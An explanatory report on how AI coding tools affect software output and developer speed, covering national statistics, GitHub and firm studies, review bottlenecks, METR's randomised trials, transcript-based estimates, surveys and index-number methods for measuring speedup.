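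National statistics can also miss faster research at AI companies. The bureau estimates the stock of research and development from past spending, adjusted for prices and depreciation. If a laboratory's researchers find twice as many improvements to its algorithms on the same budget, the stock grows no faster. The improvements affect measured output only when customers pay for a better model, or when statisticians treat a better service at the same subscription price as a price cut.

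### How large a speedup the figures could show

Even with perfect measurement, software work is too small a part of the economy for its gains to stand out in national figures. The direct effect on growth is roughly

change in growth = *s* · *p* · *m*

where *s* is the share of software work in national output, *p* is the rise in its productivity during the year, and *m* is the share of that rise which statisticians record. Suppose that software work is 2% of output and becomes 30% more productive in one year, which matches the increase in releases that Demirer and colleagues found. If statisticians record the whole gain, national growth is 0.6 percentage points higher for that year. If they miss half of it because much of the work is in-house, the effect is 0.3 points. If the improvement also takes two years instead of one, it adds only 0.15 points a year.

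Growth in output per hour fell by 0.8 points between 2024 and 2025. In February 2026, estimates of 2025 growth ranged from The Economist's 1.9% to Brynjolfsson's 2.7%, also a gap of 0.8 points. Nobody could detect an effect of 0.15 points in such data, and even 0.6 points could pass for ordinary fluctuation. Software work would have to become 50% more productive every year, with all of the gain recorded, to match the revival of the late 1990s, when productivity growth rose by about one percentage point for several years.

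The calculation leaves out gains in the industries that use software. If better software made trucking firms and hospitals much more productive, national figures would eventually show it, as they did with computers. Flat national figures are therefore evidence against large economy-wide gains, but they are hardly any evidence against a large speedup among developers.

National statistics reveal even less about AI companies. Suppose these companies pay their researchers and engineers $15 billion a year. That is about 0.05% of an economy that produces more than $30 trillion a year. If AI doubled the value of all their work in one year, and statisticians recorded every dollar of it, national growth would rise by 0.05 percentage points. The companies' spending on data centres affects GDP far more, and would do so even if their researchers worked no faster.

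## From code written to software shipped

Software projects' records are much more detailed than national statistics. GitHub, the dominant platform for storing code, logs each set of changes, called a commit, along with who made it and when. Developers group their commits into a pull request, which is a request for colleagues to review the changes and merge them into the main version of the code. Someone later packages the merged code as a numbered release. Researchers can compare these records from before and after developers start using AI to see at which stage a gain disappears.

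### Three generations of tools on GitHub

Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers by combining GitHub's public logs with confidential usage data from Microsoft, which owns GitHub. They distinguish three generations of tools. Autocomplete, which dates from 2022, suggests code as the developer types. Interactive agents edit and test code across many files while the developer watches. Autonomous agents take a task and return a finished pull request.

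People often try a new tool when they are about to do a lot of coding, so a before-and-after comparison would credit the tool with work they would have done anyway. The researchers therefore matched each adopter with a similarly active developer who had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier. They looked a year back because many apparent non-adopters in 2025 may have been using AI privately. They compared each person's output with that person's own earlier average, then took the difference within each pair. Their main estimates cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, after the first burst of experimenting had ended.

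These are the estimated increases, in per cent (the sums use unrounded figures):

| | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228 | 741 | 658 | 1,628 |
| Files changed | 51 | 187 | 52 | 290 |
| Commits | 36 | 109 | 34 | 179 |
| Pull requests | 11 | 65 | 72 | 148 |
| Projects worked on | 14 | 26 | 14 | 53 |
| Releases | 10 | 20 | – | 30 |

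The study's headline figures of 180% more commits and 30% more releases are running totals along these rows. Commits rise by about 40% with autocomplete and 140% once interactive agents are added, and projects rise by 50% in total. No single group of developers went through all three steps, since the autocomplete figures come from people who adopted it in 2022 and the others from people who adopted agents in 2025. The researchers also could not separate out the releases that autonomous agents made possible. If those agents' commits are left out as well, release growth is 30/145 of commit growth, or about one fifth instead of one sixth.

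Press reports often gave a more dramatic pair of numbers. LeadDev's *AI isn't making developers more productive* (2026) compared a 741% increase in code with a 20% increase in releases. Both figures are correct, but they cover only interactive agents. Quartz (2026) printed both sets of figures but used "code submitted for review" to mean commits in one place and pull requests in another, which makes the 140% and 65% figures look contradictory.

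The 741% is also the least reliable number in the table. As a check, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI, including Docker, which packages a program so that it runs the same way on any computer. Developers who started using Docker changed 183% more lines, made 23% more commits and published 12% more releases. Docker may itself make people more productive, so the researchers treat its effect as the most that could come from busy people picking up new tools. Subtracting all of it would leave interactive agents with 86% more commits but only 8% more releases, which is not clearly different from zero given the study's margins of error.

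The comparison between commits and releases has another weakness, which probably makes the loss look too large. The method needs a baseline of output from before adoption, so the release estimate covers only the roughly 12% of agent adopters who had published something in the preceding weeks. It misses anyone who published a first release thanks to an agent. The commit estimate covers nearly everyone, including people who hardly code, who gained the most. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% in the least active quarter of developers and by 62% in the most active. If people who publish releases resemble the most active quarter, about a third of their gain reached a release. But the gains still shrink from stage to stage at every level of activity.

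For the same reason, the percentages overstate the growth in total output. Suppose one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110. Their average gain is 55%, but together they make only 11% more commits.

### More apps, but no more use

Demirer and colleagues counted new products in four online stores, which measures how much software is released but not how much people use it. Apple's App Store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month to 13,000. New apps on Google Play had been declining for a long time, but recovered from 42,000 in January 2025 to about 60,000 a month in 2026. SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs, showed little change.

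The researchers then added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. The totals stayed roughly flat for Apple and Google and kept falling for Chrome. Meanwhile, the share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%.

Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps neither increased app use nor improved the match between apps and people's needs. The data support the first claim better than the second. If the number of launches doubles while the share that reaches ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, the number of apps that reach ten ratings still rises by a third. Some people may have switched to an app that suits them better without using their phones more.

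The flat totals could mean that the new apps are worse, or that people have limited attention for apps of any quality. The researchers could not tell which. Three months is also a short time for an unknown app to find users. And the stores leave out software that firms write for themselves or sell directly to other firms, which accounts for most professional developers' work.

### Output inside 718 firms

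Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied that hidden part. They used data from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks the work of engineering teams, covering about 700,000 workers at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. Firms adopted AI tools at different times, partly because security and legal approval took longer at some firms. Chen and Stratton used a staggered difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in each firm after adoption with the change over the same period in firms that had not yet adopted or never did. The comparison is valid if both groups would have changed in the same way without AI.

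Agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. Older AI assistants had smaller effects, and only their 9% increase in commits was statistically significant. All these gains are far below the GitHub figures, at least partly because they are averaged over whole firms, including employees who seldom used the tools.

To measure output, Chen and Stratton used data from Jira, where teams list tasks as "issues" and mark them resolved when the work goes live. Neither resolved issues nor completed features rose by a statistically significant amount. For agents, the study rules out an increase in output of more than 12%.

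A real gain in output is still possible. If one sixth of the extra commits led to extra output, resolved issues would rise by about 3%, an increase the study probably could not have detected. If resolved issues rose by 12%, the upper limit, about half of the gain in pull requests would have reached output. In both studies, then, much of the gain is lost, but the firm data leave the amount very uncertain.

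A flat count of issues could also hide growth if each issue had become a bigger job. Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue. The average prediction did not change after firms adopted AI, so teams were probably not taking on larger tasks. This measure would probably miss better work on tasks of the same size, such as more thorough testing.

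Firms might instead have kept output steady and cut staff. Total employment did not fall by more than 2.9%, but the estimate for engineers is much less precise and is consistent with a fall of up to 13.8%. Firms may therefore have used some of the gain to shrink their engineering teams.

### Why output levels off

The invented AI laboratory gained little from faster coding because coding was only part of its work. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the same point about computers in 1967. If a fraction *p* of a job becomes *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

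S = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

If coding takes up half of a job's time and becomes 2.8 times as fast, the whole job becomes 1.47 times as fast under Amdahl's law. Even if coding took no time, the job would only be twice as fast, because the other half of the work would remain.

The law assumes fixed proportions, but a team with plenty of code and few reviewers can adapt a little, for example by checking each change less carefully. Economists describe such partial flexibility with a constant-elasticity production function. Demirer and colleagues apply one to each stage of software production. If *A* times as much work arrives from the stage before, and people at this stage put in the same effort as ever, the stage's output grows by a factor of

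G = [θ · A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between the incoming work and the human effort. The weight *θ* measures how strongly output responds to a small increase in incoming work. If *θ* is one half, 1% more code gives about 0.5% more output.

The researchers estimate an elasticity of 0.25, which makes *ρ* equal to −3. With equal weights and 2.8 times as much code, in line with the 180% rise in commits, the first term is 2.8 to the power −3, or 0.046. The average of 0.046 and 1 is 0.523, and raising that to the power −1/3 gives 1.24, so 180% more code yields 24% more output. If code grows without limit, the first term shrinks to zero, the average becomes 0.5, and output rises by 26%.

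| Code, relative to before | Output, relative to before |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.16 |
| 2 | 1.21 |
| 2.8 | 1.24 |
| 10 | 1.26 |
| unlimited | 1.26 |

Once the amount of code written has roughly doubled, further growth is almost impossible to estimate from software releases alone. A measured output gain of 24%, give or take three percentage points, would fit a doubling of code as well as a hundredfold increase.

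The equal weights are only illustrative. The researchers' fit puts the weight at 0.75, which raises the ceiling for a single stage to 1.59. But in their model, code passes through three more stages between a commit and a release, and each one reduces the gain. With the fitted values, 2.8 times as many commits give 1.19 times as many releases, and unlimited commits give 1.20 times as many. The ceiling is slightly different from the one with equal weights, but the number of releases near it is just as uninformative about how much commits have increased.

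A more important assumption is that people at the later stages work no more than before. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that developers would shift their effort. In Kwa's formula for a researcher's output, people can move the hours they save to the tasks where more work is most needed. With the same elasticity and half of all time spent on coding, output rises by a factor of 1.52 when coding is 2.8 times as fast, and by at most 2.52 however fast coding becomes. A team whose developers spend their saved hours reviewing each other's code should therefore gain much more than one that leaves review to the same few people.

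The elasticity is a rough estimate. The researchers started from the increase in lines of code with autocomplete and chose the two values that best reproduced the other five autocomplete increases, from files to releases. Autocomplete suits the calculation because it only helps with writing code, but it is the oldest of the three tools, and lines of code are a poor measure. The same values don't fit the results for interactive agents. If those agents only helped people write code, pull requests should have risen by about 20%, but they rose by 65%. Demirer and colleagues infer that agents also help at later stages, for instance by summarising changes for a reviewer, which would raise the ceiling.

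### Is review the bottleneck?

A *weak link* or *bottleneck* is whichever stage limits the output of the whole chain. The formula would describe a shortage of good ideas just as well as a shortage of reviewers. Gains that shrink from stage to stage are not, on their own, evidence of either shortage, since Docker users, without any AI, also showed a much larger increase in lines of code than in releases.

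Studies of reviewers provide the best evidence that review is a bottleneck. Chen and Stratton found that after firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, more pull requests needed revision and reviewers wrote more comments. *Augmentation with Dilution* (Zhang, Jiang and Koziolek, 2026) found a similar but small effect in open-source projects. Across 11,097 GitHub repositories, review depth rose by 5.3% after agents arrived, while the number of human contributors did not change significantly. As early as 2025, *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* warned that agents were submitting pull requests faster than unchanged review processes could handle them.

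Review has slowed, but something else may be limiting output. Jellyfish, commenting on an earlier version of Chen and Stratton's study, listed several other possible explanations. Teams may be waiting for someone to decide on requirements or designs. They may spend the saved time on testing or tidying old code. Cautious managers may use AI for minor bugs rather than the features customers care about. Jellyfish sells tools for finding such problems, so it has an interest in there being many, but the first explanation fits the data well. A team can't keep resolving more issues than its planners come up with, however fast it reviews code.

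If review is the bottleneck, the remedy depends on whether reviewers face too many changes or worse ones. More reviewers would help with the volume, but worse changes also call for better agents, because a poor draft takes a reviewer's time and may never be merged. Suppose reviewers used to accept nine out of ten pull requests. If agents triple the number submitted but reviewers accept only half, reviewers have 30 pull requests to read instead of ten, and the project gets 15 merged changes instead of nine.

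METR found a similar acceptance rate under artificial conditions. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark in which agents fix real problems from open-source projects and automated tests check the fixes. METR (2026) asked maintainers of such projects to judge the agents' changes as they would any other contribution. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. The sample was small. According to The Decoder, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes.

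The agents in that experiment could not respond to comments, whereas a human developer would revise the change and resubmit it. They also dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. The 50% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often reviewers reject agents' work today. It does show that a firm that had replaced its reviewers with those tests at the time would have merged many changes that experienced maintainers didn't want.

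### What happens after the merge

Reviewers can miss faults, and a project that merges bad code needs more repairs later. The evidence on agents' merged code is mixed but doesn't suggest severe problems.

*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by agents and compared them with human ones in the same projects. The odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' pull requests. If 5% of human changes needed a fix, about 8% of agents' changes would. The agent that made the original change also wrote about 70% of the fixes, so much of the extra repair work did not fall on people, although they may still have had to notice the fault and check the repair. There was little sign at merging of which pull requests would need fixing, which makes it hard for reviewers to focus on the risky ones.

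*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days each and reached a more favourable result. Developers undid Codex's changes at about half the rate of human changes, and Devin's at 1.3 times the human rate. The rates for three other agents did not differ detectably from the human rate. Claude Code's changes needed the least later work per line, but that measure makes any agent that writes long-winded code look better. Claude Code was only negligibly better than people on a simple count of later commits to the same files.

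The two studies may disagree mostly because they measure different things. Developers undo a change that does serious damage and fix one that is mostly right. Agents' changes could therefore need more small repairs without causing serious failures more often. If people give agents the easier tasks, both comparisons make agents look better than they are.

The volume of changes seems to matter at least as much as the quality of each one. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) examined bug fixes by several agents and found that those contributing more pull requests also introduced more of the quality problems. The differences came largely from how much code each agent changed and had little to do with how carefully it worked. If a project merges three times as many changes with the same fault rate, there will be three times as many faults for someone to find.

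### Automating review

If review limits output, as the bottleneck account holds, then reducing reviewers' workload should raise it. Firms can test this, and one has come close to doing so. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software firm with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, its technology chief announced that the firm would double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

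The company met its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. Because the workforce also grew, total pull requests rose 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

Reviewers kept up by reviewing less, not by working twice as fast. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviews with at least one written comment fell from 39% to 21% of pull requests, and the other human reviews were approvals without comment. Among pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging. They didn't go through more rounds of revision, which suggests that the delay came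 from overloaded or more hesitant reviewers rather than bad drafts. Chen and Stratton found more revisions across their 718 firms, so this company may have been better than most at using agents.

Quality did not visibly suffer. Developers later undid a slightly smaller proportion of changes, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects, as well as code that works but is hard to maintain. Fewer people now read the code, so fewer can notice when a change should be undone.

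The company thus removed much of the limit that human review placed on merging in under a year. The elasticity of 0.25 describes how teams worked with autocomplete in 2022, and a firm can change how it works. Demirer and his co-authors expect such changes to become more common as AI improves, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*.

It's less certain how much of the doubling AI caused. Developers chose when to start using AI and how heavily, and the most productive ones may have used it most. The preferred estimate in He et al. is that AI raised a developer's pull requests by a factor of 1.46, but two stricter methods gave an average effect after adoption of only 14% to 18%, and one of those results was not statistically significant. The firm was also unusually well placed to benefit from AI, with no limit on spending and many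 new projects. The estimated gain was 12% in code from before 2022 and 44% in newer code. Self-selection affects all the large studies of software output. Randomised experiments avoid it, but they have mostly timed individual developers on single tasks, which doesn't measure what a whole team ships.

The tools in these studies are also already old. The adopters that Demirer and colleagues studied had all started using AI tools by the end of 2025. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the gain in commits held steady for months, then rose sharply when Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025. Current agents probably raise commits by more than 180%. If agents only write code faster, the formula implies that releases have barely increased since then. But releases could have risen a lot if agents have also become good enough to review code, and data that end in early 2026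 would not show it.

The company study by He and colleagues can't show whether review was limiting output, because it counted merged pull requests rather than finished products. The missing measurement is the number of issues resolved or features delivered at firms that have handed most of their review to AI. An increase would show that review had been holding output back. If merges double but resolved issues stay flat, faster review has only moved the delay to another stage, and the bottleneck is more likely to be deciding what to build.

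## Measuring how much faster one developer works

A count of merged pull requests doesn't measure how long a developer spent on them. Calculating the speedup on a task requires the time it takes with AI and the time it takes without. Researchers can observe only one of these, because a developer who repeats a task already knows the solution. They have estimated the other by comparing similar tasks in randomised trials, by having a language model judge records of the work, and by asking developers. METR has tried all three methods, and its results range from a slowdown to a more than tenfold speedup.

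### The trial that found a slowdown

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first trial. The researchers recruited 16 experienced developers, who listed real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. Because the developers defined each task before the coin flip, longer code or extra commits would not count as a productivity gain.

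The developers completed 246 tasks of about two hours each. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, a task speedup of 0.84 (1/1.19). The raw difference was 34%, but the researchers adjusted it because the forecasts suggested that the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder.

Becker and colleagues checked 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers knew their projects very well, and the projects were large, averaging over a million lines of code. The AI tools were unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of their suggestions. The tools also lacked the unwritten knowledge that maintainers have. Developers were too optimistic about AI, so they probably kept using it on tasks where it didn't help.

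This result is now historical, since most of the developers used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in a code editor. Becker and colleagues warned at the time that better models or less familiar code could reverse it.

### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR started a second trial in August 2025 and published the results the following February (METR, 2026). Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. A negative change means that AI saved time. The confidence interval is the range of values reasonably compatible with the data.

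| | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Task speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Late 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Late 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so the data alone don't show that AI helped. METR also judged the data unreliable, mainly because they lacked the people and tasks that AI could help most.

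Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. This had already happened to some extent in the first trial. A participant recalls in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he didn't want to risk having to do important or daunting tasks without AI.

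An invented example shows how much this selection effect can hide. A developer has ten tasks: six small repairs and four new features.

| | Tasks | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Task speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small repairs | 6 | 24 | 20 | 1.2 |
| New features | 4 | 60 | 8 | 7.5 |
| All tasks | 10 | 84 | 28 | 3.0 |

If he submits everything, the trial will measure a speedup of about 3, or 2.5 with METR's statistical method, which gives each task equal weight regardless of its length. If he holds back the new features, the trial will measure a speedup of 1.2, or 17% less time, which is almost exactly what METR found for its returning developers. The coin flip makes the comparison fair for the tasks he submits but can't correct for those he leaves out.

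The size of the bias depends on which tasks are missing as well as on how many, and nobody has data on the missing ones. METR thought the bias was limited because only a minority of developers and tasks seemed to be affected. That is only partly reassuring, because the four new features in the example are a minority of the tasks but account for 71% of the hours without AI. If the developer held back only two of them, the trial would still find a speedup of 2.25.

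Lower pay probably made the problem worse. METR paid $150 an hour in the first trial and $50 in the second. The hypothetical developer needs 13 extra hours to build one of the new features by hand. He would have earned $1,950 for those hours at the old rate, but only $650 at the new one.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If people give up on the longest tasks, the remaining ones make work without AI look faster than it is. Others said the quality of their code, or how much they tested and documented it, depended on whether they could use AI, so the times with and without AI were not for quite the same job.

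### Timing someone who runs several agents

Agents also made the speedup harder to measure, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. Suppose two tasks would each take four hours by hand. A developer gives them to two agents at once and finishes both in two hours, switching between them. She has done eight hours of work in two, a speedup of 4. But if she reports that each task took two hours, the trial will record a total of four hours and a speedup of only 2.

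She could instead report only the minutes she spent typing instructions and reading results, perhaps 20 per task. The recorded speedup would be 12-fold. That figure is right if she did other work in the remaining time, but far too high if she spent it waiting. Some participants told METR that this made it hard to report their time. METR considered the problem less severe than the missing tasks, but it will grow as people run more agents at once.

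METR thinks its estimates are probably too low. It also thinks, based on conversations with participants, that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it considers the trial only very weak evidence of how much more. The trial data would look the same if AI had made every task 1.2 times as fast and developers had not withheld any tasks.

### Giving everyone the same task

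If researchers choose the tasks, developers can't hold any back. For example, in *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a small browser game and randomly gave each student either an agent that edited the code or a chatbot that offered only short generic examples.

Students who used the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but they did much worse on questions about their own code. When all the students then had to add features without the agent, those who had used it earlier did only slightly better, even though they started from better code. A trial that measures only the time to a first working version can therefore overstate the gain on code that someone has to maintain.

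Tasks that researchers choose may also suit AI unusually well. Becker and colleagues mention an early experiment in which developers with AI took 56% less time to write a basic web server. This is a self-contained job, and the training data for AI models probably includes many examples of it.

In METR's newest design, every participant gets AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing AI model further. METR randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so Fable 5 made them about 1.8 times as fast as Opus 4.6 did.

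This avoids the refusals, since nobody has to work without AI, and counting only active hours makes it easier to time people who run several agents. But the 1.8 compares two models, not work with and without AI. If Opus 4.6 makes people 1.5 times as fast on this task as they would be without AI, then Fable 5 makes them 2.7 times as fast, but the pilot didn't measure how much Opus 4.6 speeds people up. The ratio can also exaggerate small differences in quality. If most of the improvement to a script comes in the first few hours, someone who is only slightly ahead at that point may already have matched the other group's final result.

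A comparison of models in everyday work found much smaller differences. In June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Fable 5 for 19 days. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) tracked 297 developers on GitHub who had used the model, most of whom switched to Claude Opus 4.8. The share of their pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when they had Fable 5 (confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3).

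The share of pull requests merged is a poor measure of speed. It was already 93% before Fable 5 came out, and in a sample that Hua checked, the person who opened the pull request had also merged it 95% of the time. The number of pull requests is more informative. Each developer opened 5.0 a day during the suspension and 5.2 after it ended.

This conflicts less with METR's pilot than it seems to. After Fable 5 returned, 27% of the developers' pull requests named it. Even if it made that part of their work 1.8 times as fast, they would have opened only 14% more pull requests, or about 5.7 a day. Fable 5's true advantage was probably smaller, since the comparison here was with a newer model than Opus 4.6. Hua also looked at six upgrades to other Claude models. In the week after an upgrade, developers who switched merged 2.4% more pull requests than those who didn't, with an interval from −4.9%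 to +10.2%. A large immediate jump in output is therefore unlikely, but a week may be too short for people to change how they work.

### Estimating saved time from transcripts

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code keep transcripts of what the user asked for and what the agent did. METR analysed 5,305 transcripts that seven of its technical staff generated with Claude Code in January 2026. It calculated a time savings factor for each person on each day by dividing the estimated time the work would have taken without AI by the time the person spent on it.

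To measure the time spent, METR split the day into ten-minute windows and counted those in which the person typed at least one message. It counted each window only once, even if the person was using several agents, which avoids the double counting that affected the trial.

One language model shortened the transcripts, and GPT-5 estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to produce the same successful output without AI. METR told GPT-5 to ignore failed work, time spent setting up agents, and repairs of trivial mistakes that an engineer wouldn't have made. If someone typed messages in 12 ten-minute windows, or two hours, and GPT-5 estimated nine hours for the same output, the factor for that day was 4.5.

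The person with the highest average factor, about 12, ran an average of 2.3 main agents at once. The other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.5 agents and had factors of about 2 to 6. Running more agents may well save time, but seven people are too few to establish this, and the extra tasks may be less valuable.

METR calls the factors a soft upper bound on the real gain, partly because the judge's estimates tend to be too high. When METR compared them with 34 estimates by its staff, the judge's were typically within a factor of two or three, and most were longer. Staff also tend to work on things they are good at, so they would need less time than a typical experienced engineer. The judge assesses each transcript separately, so if someone discards the work and starts again in a new session, it may count both attempts.

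People also use agents for work they would never have done by hand. For one staff member, such work made up about 47% of the estimated time in the pull requests that METR checked. These errors multiply, as they would if the judge's estimates put a developer's output at six hours of work for each hour she works. If those estimates are 50% too high, the correct figure is four hours. If she would have skipped 47% of that work without AI, only 2.1 of those four hours represent work she would have done anyway. Transcripts also leave out meetings and other work done without agents, so the speedup across a whole working day is usually even smaller.

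The bound is approximate because the measured working time can be too high or too low. Reading an agent's code for half an hour without typing adds nothing to it, while a single short message adds ten minutes. METR's heaviest user averaged 11.3 measured hours a day on 26 days of January, and it seems unlikely that he was working with Claude Code for all of that time. If he wasn't, his true factor could be higher than 12, though correcting the judge's errors would lower it.

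Epoch AI, a research group, applied a similar method to finished code. It studied 41 core contributors to the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and had three language models estimate how long each merged pull request would have taken without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the estimates totaled at least 24 hours on 8% of the days when someone contributed, up from 2% a year earlier.

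Long hours don't explain those days, because nobody can work 24 hours in a day and still sleep. But the 2% is only about two days out of 101, and the share was around 1% in the second half of 2025, so most of the increase came in 2026. The method can also put work on the wrong day, because a developer who spends three days on a change may commit it all on the last. The judges also disagreed, and for a typical pull request the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. Like METR, Epoch AI treats its estimates as an upper bound on the time saved.

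### Asking developers

Surveys are much cheaper than trials and can cover work that leaves no transcript. From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. Respondents reported median gains of 3x in speed and 1.4x to 2x in value.

The range comes from three questions METR asked about value: how many months respondents would have needed to produce last month's value without AI, how many copies of themselves without AI their team would need to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. The first and third answers should be consistent, since someone who would have needed two months should have produced half the value in one. But the typical answers differed noticeably, which suggests that people find such questions hard.

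The sample may also be unrepresentative. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and they may have had especially strong views about AI. Users of Claude Code and Codex reported larger gains than other respondents.

The best evidence that people misjudge their own speedup comes from METR's first trial. Before starting, the developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%. Afterwards they estimated that it had reduced their time by 20%, but it had actually increased it by 19%. Their mistake was specifically about AI's effect, since their forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the time the tasks took (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). Experts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine learning researchers 38%.

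The developers thought AI made them 1.25 times as fast, but the real figure was 0.84, so they overestimated their speedup by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey respondents overestimated theirs by the same factor, their threefold speed gain would really be about twofold, and the value uplift would be between 0.9 and 1.3. This is only a rough illustration, because the error comes from 16 people who used much weaker tools on code they knew well. It may be smaller now that the gains are easier to notice.

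METR found some signs that large claims are still exaggerated. Seven respondents gave a value uplift of at least 10 on two or more of the questions. METR was able to examine public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. But they may have been too pessimistic, or their work may have suited AI less.

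The wording of a survey question can also leave out lost time. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of one company, includes a survey that asked respondents how much time their own tools had saved or lost them. This omits the time they spent dealing with material colleagues produced with AI. An engineer might save five hours by sending out long AI-written designs that take colleagues more than five hours in total to read, and accurate answers to the question would include only the saving. METR recommends that AI companies, which also survey their staff, ask about value instead of speed and prioritize surveying managers or productivity researchers over the people doing the work.

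### Which way each method errs

Trials in which developers choose their own tasks now underestimate the speedup, because the most enthusiastic users and the most suitable tasks are missing. Fixed-task trials are more likely to overestimate the speedup on ordinary work, especially if the task is self-contained and nobody has to maintain the result. Transcript studies also overestimate the speedup. When METR asked several staff members how much faster Claude Code had made them, all their answers were below the judge's estimates. Surveys probably overestimate it too, particularly when the questions are about speed.

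For experienced developers around the start of 2026, the true task speedup was therefore probably above the 1.04 to 1.22 in METR's trial and below the 3 in its survey. This range is wide, and the trial and survey covered different people with somewhat different tools. METR's transcript-based speedup factors don't narrow it much, because the highest are well above 3 and the lowest are inside the range.

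Changes over time are also hard to interpret, because the errors can change with the tools. As agents improve, more developers will refuse to work without them, so a trial could keep finding a small speedup while the real one grew quickly. Survey respondents put their value uplift at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and expected 2.5 for March 2027. Some of that increase is probably real, but respondents gave the 2025 figure from memory, and METR's trial participants in that period believed they were working faster when they were actually slower.

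## Changes in the kind of work that counts do not register

AI changes which tasks people do as well as how fast they do them. An engineer's speedup therefore depends on whether we time the tasks she did before AI or the ones she does now.

In an example from METR, an engineer writes documents and pull requests. A document takes her an hour with or without AI, while a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The value of her work is the square root of the product of the two counts. Her best use of ten hours is five documents and one pull request without AI, or five of each with it.

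| | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks: 5 documents, 1 pull request | 10 | 6 | 1.67 |
| New tasks: 5 documents, 5 pull requests | 30 | 10 | 3.00 |

The value of her work rises from √5 to √25, a value uplift of 2.24, which lies between the two speedups.

Cunningham and Whitfill write the two measures as formulas. Let *t₀* and *t₁* be the hours a task takes without and with AI, and *x₀* and *x₁* the number of times someone does it before and after AI arrives. Adding up over all tasks,

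old-task speedup = Σ t₀x₀ / Σ t₁x₀

new-task speedup = Σ t₀x₁ / Σ t₁x₁

Economists face the same choice when they measure inflation. A Laspeyres index compares the cost of last year's shopping basket in both years, and a Paasche index does the same with this year's basket. If hours replace prices, the old-task speedup is one divided by a Laspeyres index, and the new-task speedup is one divided by a Paasche index.

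Value uplift lies between the two. With AI, the engineer could do her old tasks in six hours and spend the other four on more of the same, producing 1.67 times as much of everything. She chose a different mix, so it must be worth at least 1.67 times her old output to her. Without AI, she could have produced one third of her new output in ten hours. She preferred five documents and one pull request, so her new output is worth at most three times her old one. The argument assumes that doubling all her output doubles its value, and that she knows how much AI speeds up each task. If she misjudges the speedup, value uplift can fall outside the range.

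The range widens quickly as AI improves. If the engineer in METR's example could write pull requests 25 times as fast, her old-task speedup would be 1.92, her value uplift 5 and her new-task speedup 13.

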